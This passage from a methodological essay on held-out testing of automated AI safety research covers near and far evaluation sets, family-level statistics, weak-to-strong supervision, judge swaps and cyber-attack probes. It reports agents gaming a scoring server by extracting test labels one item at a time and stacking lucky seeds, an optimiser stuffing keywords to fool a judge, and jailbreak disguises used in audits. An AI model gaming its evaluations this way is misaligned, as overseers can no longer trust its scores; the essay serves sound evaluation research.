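If the reproducer's model performs as well as the explorer's, whatever the explorer learned from the validation set must have fitted into the description. The eight tasks covered tables of census and gene data, sentiment in film reviews, two image-classification sets, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

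The explorers produced 41 successive best models. Given a 32-token description, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, on 38 of them. The three failures were on the image-classification sets. One language-modelling method with about 30 settings could be reproduced from 16 tokens but not from eight. On the six tasks where the researchers tried a blank description, the reproducers scored close to the explorer's first attempt, so they weren't simply relying on what Claude already knew.

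The team also ran the explorers with one bit of feedback per round, "improved" or "did not improve". These explorers did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. One-bit feedback also allows a proper guarantee, because the run stopped after 50 submissions or seven improvements, and a list of 50 answers with at most seven improvements can take far fewer forms than 2⁵⁰. For 5,000 items, the simplest version of the bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. A tighter version for pass-or-fail scores gave between 0.6 and 2.5 points across the five classification tasks, and the largest gap the team observed between validation and held-out scores was 1.9 points.

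Then the researchers tried to make the explanation fail. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The reproducers, now given 128 tokens, failed to match the explorer at any of these 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

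This is good evidence that agents that see only scores overfit less than they could in the worst case, and it suggests an easy check for safety searches. A team can give a fresh agent a two-line description of the winning method and see whether it reproduces the gain. If it doesn't, the gain may have depended on the particular test items or a lucky seed, though a few methods that really work will also fail this check.

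The guarantee for the reproducers is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description and 5,000 items, the bound is about 20 percentage points, so the case for compression depends on the experiments. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, and chance can affect results much more on a safety benchmark with 300. Claude may also have seen some of the public validation data during training.

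The validation and held-out sets were random parts of the same pool, so the experiment covers only near sets. Short descriptions don't protect against shortcuts. The star-and-moon network learned to "classify by location", a three-word rule that a fresh agent could reproduce perfectly.

### Far sets

With a far set, the team wants to know how a method will do in families it hasn't met, and the families in the test are a sample of those. Suppose a method's average score differs from family to family with a standard deviation of τ. Within a family, scores on single items have a standard deviation of σ. If the team tests k families with m items each, the variance of the overall average is

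τ²/k + σ²/(km)

The team can shrink the second term by adding items, but it has to add families to shrink the first. All the items in a family share that family's deviation from the average, so more of them only give a more precise measurement of that deviation.

Suppose τ = 0.15 and σ = 0.5, the largest standard deviation a pass-or-fail item can have. Three families of 300 items each then give a variance of 0.0225/3 + 0.25/900, so the standard error is 0.088. Using ten times as many items in the same three families would reduce it only to 0.087, while adding three more families of 300 would reduce it to 0.062. A team that can't add items would still do better to spread the same 900 over more families, because six families of 150 give 0.063.

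The 900 items are therefore only as informative as 35 items that each come from a different family. A near set of 900 items has a standard error of 0.017, but it estimates only the score on one source. Estimating the score on new families with the same precision would take 84 families of 300 items each.

The calculation so far assumed that τ was known. In practice the team has to estimate it from the families it tested, and with three families the estimate is very rough. The usual way to account for this is a t-interval. The team averages the scores within each family, divides the standard deviation of those averages by √k, and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on k. For three families and 95% confidence the factor is 4.3, which makes the interval about ±0.38 in the example.

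Suppose the three family averages are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50. The overall average is 0.65, and the interval runs from 0.28 to just above 1, which covers most of what the team might have guessed before running the test. Pooling the 900 items and treating them as independent would have given an interval of 0.62 to 0.68. Most software does this by default, so it is easy to do by accident.

The standard error depends on the claim. If the email assistant's developers promise resistance to only these three attack families, they have tested every family in the claim, so the τ²/k term drops out and the standard error is 0.017 again. If they promise resistance to "attacks like these", the term returns because the claim includes families they haven't tested.

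Comparisons between methods are often more precise than the scores themselves. If one family is hard for every method, its difficulty cancels when the team subtracts one method's score from another's on the same items. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.05 across families and 0.5 across items, three families of 300 items each give a standard error of 0.033 and an interval of ±0.14. Blum and Hardt similarly compare submissions item by item because competing models tend to fail on the same items. A far set with few families may therefore show that a method beats the untrained model even when it can't show how well the method works.

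### When a method passes in every family

Safety teams often want to know something simpler, namely in what share of families the method fails. Suppose the share is p. If the team draws k families at random, the chance that the method passes in all of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after a clean sweep:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Families tested, 300 items each | Standard error of the average | 95% t-interval | Share of families where the method could still fail after passing in all |
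|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.088 | ±0.38 | 63% |
| 6 | 0.062 | ±0.16 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.048 | ±0.11 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.034 | ±0.07 | 14% |

A method that passes on all three families tested could still fail on well over half of all families. Getting the upper bound on its failure rate below 5% takes passes on 59 families, and there may not be 59 known families of attack. With a pass on only one family, the bound is 95%, and a t-interval can't be calculated because one result gives no estimate of spread. Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark for each failure, so each of their results is a test on one family. Together, the ten results can address a different question, which is how often methods found by such a search carry over to a new benchmark, with k = 10.

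A failure is more informative than a success, because one clear failure in three families is enough to refute the claim that the method works in all of them.

These numbers are valid only if the families are a random sample of those the claim covers, which they rarely are. Teams fill a far set with families they have heard of that have a published benchmark and code that still runs. Developers have also had time to train against published attacks. If the chosen families are easier than the rest, the true failure rate can exceed the bound by an amount that no formula can determine.

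Counting families takes judgement. A team that counts ten role-play jailbreaks as ten families rather than one will report a bound of 26% instead of 95%. Three models that different companies trained on much the same data may also be closer to one family than to three. When the grouping is doubtful, the team should use the coarser one, which gives the wider interval, and treat even that interval as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

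Choosing among methods is also riskier on a far set than on a near one. If ten equally good methods each have independent errors of 0.088, the best-looking one will seem better than it is by about 0.14. The formulas here describe only the one method that the search found. Estimating how good the methods from such a search are in general requires repeating the whole search, which takes a lot of compute.

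### What near data cannot reveal

Given how noisy far sets are, it is tempting to do without them. A team could measure the score on a near set precisely, measure how different the material in use is, and calculate what to expect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such a calculation would need. They consider yes-or-no classifiers, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

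target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the classifier's error on material like the development set, which a near set measures well.

The divergence, d, measures how different the source and target material look to classifiers of the type in question. It is twice the largest gap that any pair of these classifiers can produce between how often they disagree on the source material and how often they disagree on the target material. A team can estimate d from unlabelled items by training a classifier to tell source from target. The divergence is larger when that classifier is more accurate.

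The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors that a single classifier can achieve on the two kinds of material. It is small if one classifier can get both right.

The proof compares the team's classifier with that best joint classifier, h*. On the target material, the team's classifier has an error rate no higher than that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source it is at most the sum of their error rates. The target error of the team's classifier is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates on the source and target.

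If a probe is wrong on 5% of development requests, half the divergence is 0.10, and λ is 0.02, then the probe's error in use is at most 17%. The theorem applies to probes because they are classifiers of limited complexity, but it is only an analogy for methods that retrain a whole language model.

Nobody can compute λ without knowing the right answers on the target material, because one of its two terms is an error on that material. A near set contains no target items, so making it larger doesn't help. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that adding unlabelled target items doesn't help either.

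In their example, evenly spaced points on a line alternate between the source, where every label is 0, and the target, where every label is 1. A classifier can only choose a cut-off, labelling everything to its left 1 and everything else 0. A cut-off at the left end gets every source point right, and one at the right end gets every target point right. If the points lie close together, source and target look almost identical to these classifiers, so the divergence d is close to zero. But no cut-off is right about both, and λ is close to 1. A team that looked only at source scores and unlabelled target points would see no errors and hardly any divergence, yet its classifier would mislabel nearly every target point.

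A better algorithm can't avoid this problem. In a second world where the target points have the label 0 and everything else is the same, the team would see the same data as in the first. Any classifier the team chose would have error rates in the two worlds that add up to 1, so in one of them it would be wrong at least half the time.

A large divergence is no more conclusive than a small one. The same paper describes two cases in which the target is a small region at one end of the line, so the divergence is nearly the same in both. λ is also small in both, but the classifier that does best on the source gets every target item wrong in one case and every target item right in the other.

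Something similar could happen to the email assistant. Suppose that every instruction inside a message in the development data is an attack, but in use some instructions come from colleagues and the user wants the assistant to follow them. The office messages may look much like the development data, so a classifier trained to tell them apart would find little difference. A filter that blocks every instruction would score perfectly on the near set and make the assistant useless in the office. Thirty correctly labeled office messages would probably reveal this problem, while another 30,000 items from the development source would not.

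## Holding out datasets and task types

A safety team that needs labelled data from outside its development source usually turns to another dataset, because public ones are cheap and already include answers. But a new dataset can resemble the old one in the respect that matters. This happened in the weak-to-strong search by Wen and colleagues, who also ran a better test.

### A new distribution with the old shortcuts

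Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of a problem people may face later, when they have to train AI systems that are better at a task than they are, using labels that contain their own mistakes. In the experiment, a weak model takes the people's place. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the agents had to use its unreliable labels to train a student eight times as large, Qwen3-4B-Base. Their score was the performance gap recovered:

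PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

All three terms are accuracies, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on the true labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

The team prepared three yes-or-no judgement tasks. Each had an in-distribution test, drawn from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test.

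| Task | Training data and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, an American school competition |
| Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

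The two human researchers reached 0.23 on the chat task by tuning four published methods for seven days. The nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, and all shared their findings and code.

The search ran on chat because maths and coding had proved too easy to game, although the researchers had tried to prevent this. In the coding data, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty. They also took the programs from several language models, so that it couldn't guess the label from the style of any one of them.

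The agents found other patterns. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was often right. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer every time. In coding, the programs came from several models as a precaution, which let the agents group them by model and work out which groups were more often correct.

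Such methods also passed the out-of-distribution tests, apparently because the patterns came from how the team had assembled the candidate solutions. Using new and often harder problems didn't change that. Older benchmarks have the same weakness. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces an image dataset for testing reliance on misleading patterns, gives the example of a satellite-image benchmark whose test pictures were taken several years after the training pictures. The later date makes the test harder but doesn't reverse the misleading correlations in the training data.

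Whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on what the experiment is meant to show. Taking the majority answer is a legitimate way to raise a model's score in mathematics, and it would probably work on many other datasets. It's a shortcut here because the experiment is about learning from a flawed teacher, and the majority rule ignores the teacher. It would also fail on problems that most models get wrong, where good supervision would be most useful. Nobody can tell which correlations are harmless without knowing the distributions to which a model should generalise, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) criticises researchers for rarely specifying them.

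### How the test set became a development set

The agents never had the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. The 0.97 is therefore a development score, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set, including its out-of-distribution part, became a validation set.

Unlimited scoring allowed two kinds of cheating on any task. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process, so that luck accumulated over the rounds. Agents also extracted labels from the server by changing their prediction for one test item at a time and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. They did this for the five items they were least sure about. With 1,000 test items, one ordinary submission and 1,000 altered ones would be enough to reveal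 every label.

Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work, which is too few for a practical search. At looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. That deals with the known cases, but ordinary selection on the test score still affects the remaining methods.

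### Moving the methods to another task

The researchers had kept maths and coding out of the search, so they could use them for a more distant test. They took two methods the agents had found on chat and applied them to both tasks. They allowed themselves to retune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) but not to add or remove components.

The method that had scored 0.97 on chat reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding.

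The maths and coding data still contained their shortcuts, so it may seem odd to trust them here. The difference is that the agents had developed these two methods on chat scores alone, and had no opportunity to fit them to the patterns in the other tasks. A far dataset doesn't have to be free of shortcuts, provided that its shortcuts differ from the ones that raised scores during the search. (A general method can still pick up a new shortcut by accident. A student that trains on the maths data might learn to favour the most frequent answer without anyone having planned it.)

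The 0.94 on maths is also evidence that the 0.97 on chat was not mainly due to a lucky seed or stolen test labels. Neither would help with maths problems, so a method that relied on them should have fallen back towards the human baselines. A held-out set closer to the chat data would have shown this with less noise, but it would have missed the fall to 0.47 on coding.

Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, the answers the student gives before any training on the task. These were much weaker on code than on maths. The method therefore requires a student that is already fairly good at the task. A team could check this in advance on any task with known answers, but would have trouble doing so when people can't reliably judge the answers, which is the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

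Because the methods were retuned, the test shows only that the recipe carries over to new tasks when someone adjusts the settings, not that the finished method does. Any tuning on the items used for the reported scores would also make those scores somewhat too high. Two methods and two tasks are thin evidence, but they do show that when a method scores high on one task, its effect on another can range from near-complete transfer to harm.

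### Ten failures, each with an unseen benchmark

In the ten searches by Chen and colleagues, each with its own unseen benchmark, agents optimised the geometric mean of the headroom closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero on this measure, so the agents had to find methods that improved results on every benchmark. The ten winning methods closed 59% of the headroom on average, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

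For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmarks. If the search had found nothing that carried over and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The result also gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of failures for which a top method chosen this way would not help.

The ten failures are not a random sample, because the team chose ones that already had public benchmarks and paired each with a model that had clear room to improve. Beating the untrained model is also a lenient test, because a one-point gain counts as much as a forty-point gain. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average, and a pass-or-fail score on 200 items can have a standard error of 3.5 points. The ten wins are good evidence that the methods' gains carry over, but they don't establish how large those gains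 are.

The most distant test was the Petri audit. For this, the team looked at the leading methods for each failure and picked the one that did best on the unseen benchmark. The benchmark thereby became a selection set for the audit, while the audit itself served as the final test. (The ten wins are unaffected, since they concern the top method on the leaderboard whatever its score elsewhere.)

Each failure had its own short brief, which named the mechanism and told the auditor model to invent a scenario rather than reuse a known template. For jailbreaks, the auditor had to make a clearly harmful request and disguise it in its own way, such as with a role-play, a hypothetical question or a claim of authority. The judge scored a clear refusal 1, a refusal that gave some vague help 2 to 4, meaningful partial help 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help 8 to 10. The audits lasted one, three or five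 turns, and the trained models were safer than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length.

This is a strong result because the audit changes the scenario, format and scorer together and keeps only the mechanism. However, the audit is somewhat closer to the development setup than it appears. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the agents that invented the methods were Claude Opus 4.8, so the audit and the methods may reflect similar standards of good behaviour. All the conversations about a given failure also came from one brief, so they are not independent.

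### What a higher place on the leaderboard is worth

Even if the winning method passes, the search may have been wrong to rank it above the others. To check the ranking, Chen and colleagues audited eight methods from different places on the leaderboard, four for deception and four for prompt injection, with 100 three-turn audits of each. They chose only from methods that had passed the capability checks and had a development score above zero. Lower audit scores are safer.

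| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

From the lowest development scores to the middling ones, a higher score was associated with much safer behaviour in the audit. Above the middle, a higher score made almost no difference. For prompt injection, the middling method gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. For deception, the winner did no better than the middling method. Honesty training, at the bottom of the ranking, had a positive development score but made the model significantly worse than it was without the training.

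The team poses this as a question rather than a result, because four methods for each of two failures can't show whether the benefit really levels off. They offer three explanations:

- The development benchmarks may have a ceiling. Once a method satisfies them, further gains need not correspond to anything the audit measures.
- The models may have reached a floor. They have fewer than seven billion parameters and each method trains for only half an hour, so the better methods may already be close to the safest behaviour available.
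- The benefit may grow with the logarithm of the development score, in which case it never levels off. If each doubling of the headroom closed were worth the same amount, going from 2.5% to 40% would bring four times as much as going from 40% to 80%.

Lucky selection could contribute too, by exaggerating the winner's lead over a middling method on the development score.

There were also too few audits to detect a modest difference. For deception, the middling method scored 5.42 ± 0.64 and the winner scored 5.65 ± 0.61. If the errors are independent, the winner is 0.23 ± 0.88 points worse, so it could actually be better by more than half a point. Narrowing the margin of error to half a point would take about 310 audits of each method.

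Two more experiments in the same study show that development scores can misrank methods. The team repeated the searches for sycophancy and power seeking, but let the agents train a method only if a judge considered it surprising enough. For sycophancy, the surprising method closed 34% of the headroom in development, against 23% for the ordinary one, yet it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two methods tied at 41% in development, but the surprising one was far safer in the audit. Although these are single runs, a team that looked only at the development scores would have chosen the worse method for sycophancy and had no basis for choosing between the two for power seeking.

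The last few points gained on the leaderboard during a search may matter little. Among methods in the upper half, it makes sense to give more weight to results on a selection set, or to simplicity, than to small differences in the development score.

### Holding out a whole domain

A dataset usually belongs to a subject area, and a team can hold out the whole area. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a human-designed training method in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution in them. They trained a baseline model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing.

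The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The researchers also trained a model on a broader set of conversations with health and science removed, and it still improved on health evaluations. Testing transfer in both directions makes it much harder to attribute the gains to overlapping subject matter.

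Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the new conversations themselves had caused the improvement. They trained a model on the broader set but rewarded general helpfulness instead. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model trained with the original reward had improved on seven of them. Researchers running a safety search can check the winning method in the same way, by keeping the training data, replacing the part of the method thought to cause the improvement, and seeing whether the score on the far evaluation set falls.

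The evaluations were far from the training data in subject but closer in behaviour. Truthfulness about medicines is similar to truthfulness about code, and several of the evaluations measured deception. The result supports the claim that a trait learned in one subject carries over to others, but it is weaker evidence about traits that the training never rewarded.

### Holding out the scorer

When a language model grades the answers, a search can improve its score by fitting that model's preferences. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports on models trained to score well with small judges of 1.7 billion parameters. All of them eventually received very high scores from the judge used in training. But scores from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell very low for models whose small judge gave a verdict without reasoning first. Models whose small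 judge did reason scored better with the larger judge, but their scores also fell as training went on.

Automated searches find such weaknesses without instructions to look for them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser raised the score by rewriting a prompt so that every explanation began with a block of meaningless stock phrases full of keywords that the judge rewarded.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained models on tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools, for example to delete files and free up disk space. Two judges, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, rated the training examples. Models trained on one judge's ratings were then scored by the other judge on 72 tasks they had not seen in training. A model that had learned only the quirks of its training judge would gain little from them under the second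 judge.

Swapping judges takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to skip it. But both of Plaut's judges followed the same instructions, including a list of risks written for each task. If the list leaves out a danger, both judges will miss it. Testing for such omissions requires a different rubric or a person who reads the transcripts.

The judge also needs a held-out test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 cases. On the full set of 54 cases, it agreed on 51.9%. If the 54 included those 15, the judge agreed with people on only about 41% of the 39 cases not used to adjust it.

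### Rules for picking a far dataset

1. Prefer a dataset that other people built from other raw material, with different labellers or graders. Shortcuts often come from the way somebody assembled the items, so harder problems from the same production line make a weak far set.

2. Try the obvious shortcuts on it before the search begins. Write programs that always pick the most frequent answer, prefer the longest one or refuse every request, and score them on the candidate dataset. If a trivial program does well, the dataset can't expose a method that relies on the same trick. A set of harmful requests, for instance, needs harmless ones mixed in.

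3. Where possible, reverse the suspected shortcut. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that models that relied completely on a misleading correlation did worse than chance when the test data flipped it, which is a much clearer sign than a modest drop. In the coding task, the team could have selected programs so that the model whose programs were usually correct was now usually wrong. Such a score is a diagnosis, and it will be lower than the score to expect in normal use.

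4. Build another test after the search. None of the researchers in the weak-to-strong study predicted the agents' tricks, so a list drawn up in advance will be incomplete. Somebody should read the winning method, write down what it might be exploiting and collect material in which that pattern is absent.

5. Make sure the dataset can register a success. Chen and colleagues required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark, and each benchmark to have at least 25 independently graded items. They also read about 25 examples and 25 responses by hand. If a method depends on some ability of the model, check that the model has this ability on the new task, and decide beforehand whether its absence would excuse a failure.

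6. Use more than one far dataset. In a run that optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 69% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the usual held-out test, but 2% and −12% on two others it had not seen. InjecAgent alone would have made it look like a success. It also helps to have a dataset at an intermediate distance. In the midtraining experiment by OpenAI, the effect was already smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook than on the questions behind the training documents, which was an early sign that it would fade.

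7. Write down which settings anyone may retune on the new dataset, and set aside separate items for the tuning.

8. Score a few middling methods along with the winner. If they do just as well on the far set, the search has probably gone past the point where its development score is a useful guide, and the team should change the development benchmarks before paying for more rounds.

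## Holding out attack families

Some safety methods have to work against people who are trying to defeat them. To test a defence such as a jailbreak filter or a detector of fake voices, a team has to hold out attacks as well as datasets. It can do so at four distances:

1. New prompts under a known attack. The team takes an attack that the search has scored and uses it on harmful requests that the search has not. A defence that fails here has probably learned the requests instead of the attack.
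2. New variants of a known attack. The attack works in the same way but uses another template, or another language model writes it. This tests whether the defence depends on details that an attacker can easily change.
3. An unseen attack family. If the development attacks were all role-play, for example, the test might translate requests into a rare language. This tests whether the defence responds to the harm in a request or only to the marks of particular attacks.
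4. An attacker who adapts. A person or program tries the defence, sees what gets through and revises the attack. This tests how the defence holds up against attacks made for it.

A team can collect new prompts, variants and families before the search begins, but an adaptive attacker needs a finished defence to work on.

Published collections of attacks can be narrower than they look. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on a public release of twelve attack families. In one family, the prompts all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so the researchers built 850 replacements, each with a different request. The twelve families also overlap. Three use the same kind of persuasive rewriting with different models, two add a suffix to the request, and two have an attacking model refine its prompts. Merging each group leaves eight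 families. If a detector passes on all eight, the 95% upper bound on the share of families where it could still fail is 31%, compared with 22% for twelve.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested cyber-attack probes at several of these distances. Each probe combines Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations for every token of a prompt, at a layer halfway through the model, into a single score. The system flags the request if the score is above a threshold. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation.

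The team used nine kinds of material. Validation data served to set each probe's threshold and to choose among training runs with different seeds.

| Material | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary coding prompts with a very long context | No | No | Yes |
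| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack requests inside a very long context | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Automated red teaming | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column. The prompts also shift in smaller ways, even in rows marked "yes" in all three columns. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, and the ordinary validation and test prompts came from another. None of those validation prompts involved coding, while all of the test prompts did.

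The results below are the percentages of attacks that five of the probes missed.

| Probe | Short attacks | Long context | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 | 48 |
| Standard attention | 10 | 88 | 36 | 2 | 43 |
| AlphaEvolve, early variant | 9 | 8 | 33 | 42 | 28 |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 10 | 5 | 32 | 11 | 28 |
| Rolling means, the team's own design | 9 | 3 | 26 | 2 | 42 |

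On short attacks, the last four probes have miss rates within 1.4 percentage points of one another, so a test on new samples of that kind would give little reason to prefer one. On long contexts, the same four miss between 3% and 88% of attacks. The standard attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt, and a short harmful request can have almost no effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The better designs use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead.

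No probe design performs best on every distribution shift. The final AlphaEvolve probe is much better than the standard attention probe on long contexts and red teaming but worse on known jailbreaks. The search started from an attention probe, a type that misses only 2% of the jailbreaks, but the early variant misses 42%, and the team could not have predicted this from the short-attack scores.

These percentages depend on the threshold as well as the design. The team set the threshold by weighting missed attacks against false alarms. In another analysis, which gave missed attacks a fifth of that weight, the final AlphaEvolve probe missed 30% of long-context attacks and 47% of jailbreaks. A probe can also miss few attacks because it flags nearly everything. One variant missed no long-context attacks and only 4% of the red-teaming attacks, but it flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts. An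 evaluation set of attacks far from the development data therefore also needs harmless prompts that are equally far from it.

### What AlphaEvolve had already seen

The search for new probe designs used the data differently from the table of splits, which shows the data used to train the probes' weights. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. It trained each one on 70% of the short attacks and ordinary short prompts in the training data, set a threshold with the other 30%, and scored the result on validation data. The score was the largest of several weighted error rates. Missed attacks had a weight of 4 and false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 200, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% counted as much as missing 5% of the attacks.

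One of those error rates was for attacks in long contexts. (Kramár and colleagues' main text and appendix differ on whether it also counted harmless long-context prompts.) No AlphaEvolve probe was trained on long prompts, but the search kept the designs that did well on them. This made long-context attacks part of the development set, so the final probe's 5% error rate does not show how it performs on attacks far from that set. The researchers built their own designs to fix failures on long contexts, so those designs have a milder version of the same problem.

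Conversely, the search didn't use multi-turn attacks, but the team added them to the training data when it retrained the finished designs.

Jailbreaks and red teaming were not used in the search or the training, so they are the real far tests of the AlphaEvolve probes. They differ from the development data mainly in attack family. The team made the jailbreak set by applying published jailbreaks to the harmful requests in the short-attack test set. The subject and the monitored model stayed the same, so the change in misses can be attributed to the jailbreaks. The early variant missed 9% of the plain requests and 42% of the jailbroken ones. But an unseen family can also be easier to detect than a familiar one. The standard attention probe's misses fell from 10% to 2%, perhaps because the jailbreak text itself gives the attack away.

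The jailbreak set has 17,108 prompts, but it is only as varied as the list of jailbreaks used to build it. The set also differs little from the development data in other ways, so it provides no evidence about unseen jailbreaks of requests for help with biological weapons, for example.

Automated search also complicates the common practice of testing on unseen families by leaving out one family at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions to a model. The researchers trained it on three attack families and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. But success on all four families is compatible with failure on up to 53% of families. The harmless prompts in each test also came from the same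 source as those in training, so a detector that had only learned to recognise that source could do well against any attack.

For a fixed design, each round of such a test requires only one more training run. If a search chose the design, the team has to repeat the whole search each time without the left-out family. Otherwise, scores on that family will already have influenced the design, as scores on long contexts did with AlphaEvolve. Few teams will run four searches, so it is usually more practical to set aside one or two families from the start.

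### Seeds and designs

Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The chosen seed's test loss, a weighted average of the error rates, was on average 0.008 lower than the median seed's. Replacing the simplest linear probe with the best design lowered the test loss from 0.064 to 0.025, about five times as much. A held-out test that varied only the seed would have measured a minor source of error.

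Seeds still affect scores enough to distort a search. The AlphaEvolve designs improved less on the test data than their search scores suggested, and the researchers attributed some of the early progress to lucky seeds.

The validation data were also a poor guide to which seed would do best on the test. Across the ten designs with reported figures, the best seed on the test data would have improved on the median seed by about 0.021. Part of that gain is luck on the test itself, but the validation data also contained only short prompts, so they could not be used to pick out seeds that happened to be good at long contexts or jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led to better choices.

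### Unseen attacks on image classifiers

Computer vision researchers faced the same problem earlier. An attacker can make an image classifier fail by adding a carefully chosen distortion to a picture, and the usual defence is to train the classifier on distorted pictures. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against the most popular attack, which can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, and then tested the classifiers on other attacks, including simulated fog and snow.

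Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so raw accuracies are not comparable across attacks. Kang and colleagues therefore divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy that any model reached after training against that same attack. A score of 100 means that the model matches that best accuracy. The table shows how the scores changed as they allowed larger distortions in training.

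| Largest pixel change in training | Score on the training attack | Score on a related attack | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 31 |
| 4 | 72 | 74 | 42 |
| 8 | 83 | 72 | 42 |
| 16 | 89 | 60 | 38 |
| 32 | 88 | 42 | 32 |

The scores all rise together until the pixel change reaches 4. Beyond that, the score on the training attack keeps rising, to 89, while the average on the six other attacks falls. A search that optimised the score on the training attack would choose a pixel change of 16 and do worse on unseen attacks than if it had stopped at 4. The overfitting is even clearer on the related attack, which limits the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel. The score on that attack drops from 74 to 60 over the same range. New variants of a known attack can therefore reveal overfitting before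 the team uses up a scarce unseen family.

Training on more attacks helped surprisingly little. The best model trained on the related attack alone averaged 50.7 on the six unseen attacks. Training on both attacks took twice the compute and raised the average to 50.9. The strength of the test attacks also matters. One model appeared to resist an unseen image-warping attack, but only when the warping was slight.

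### Known and unknown fake voices

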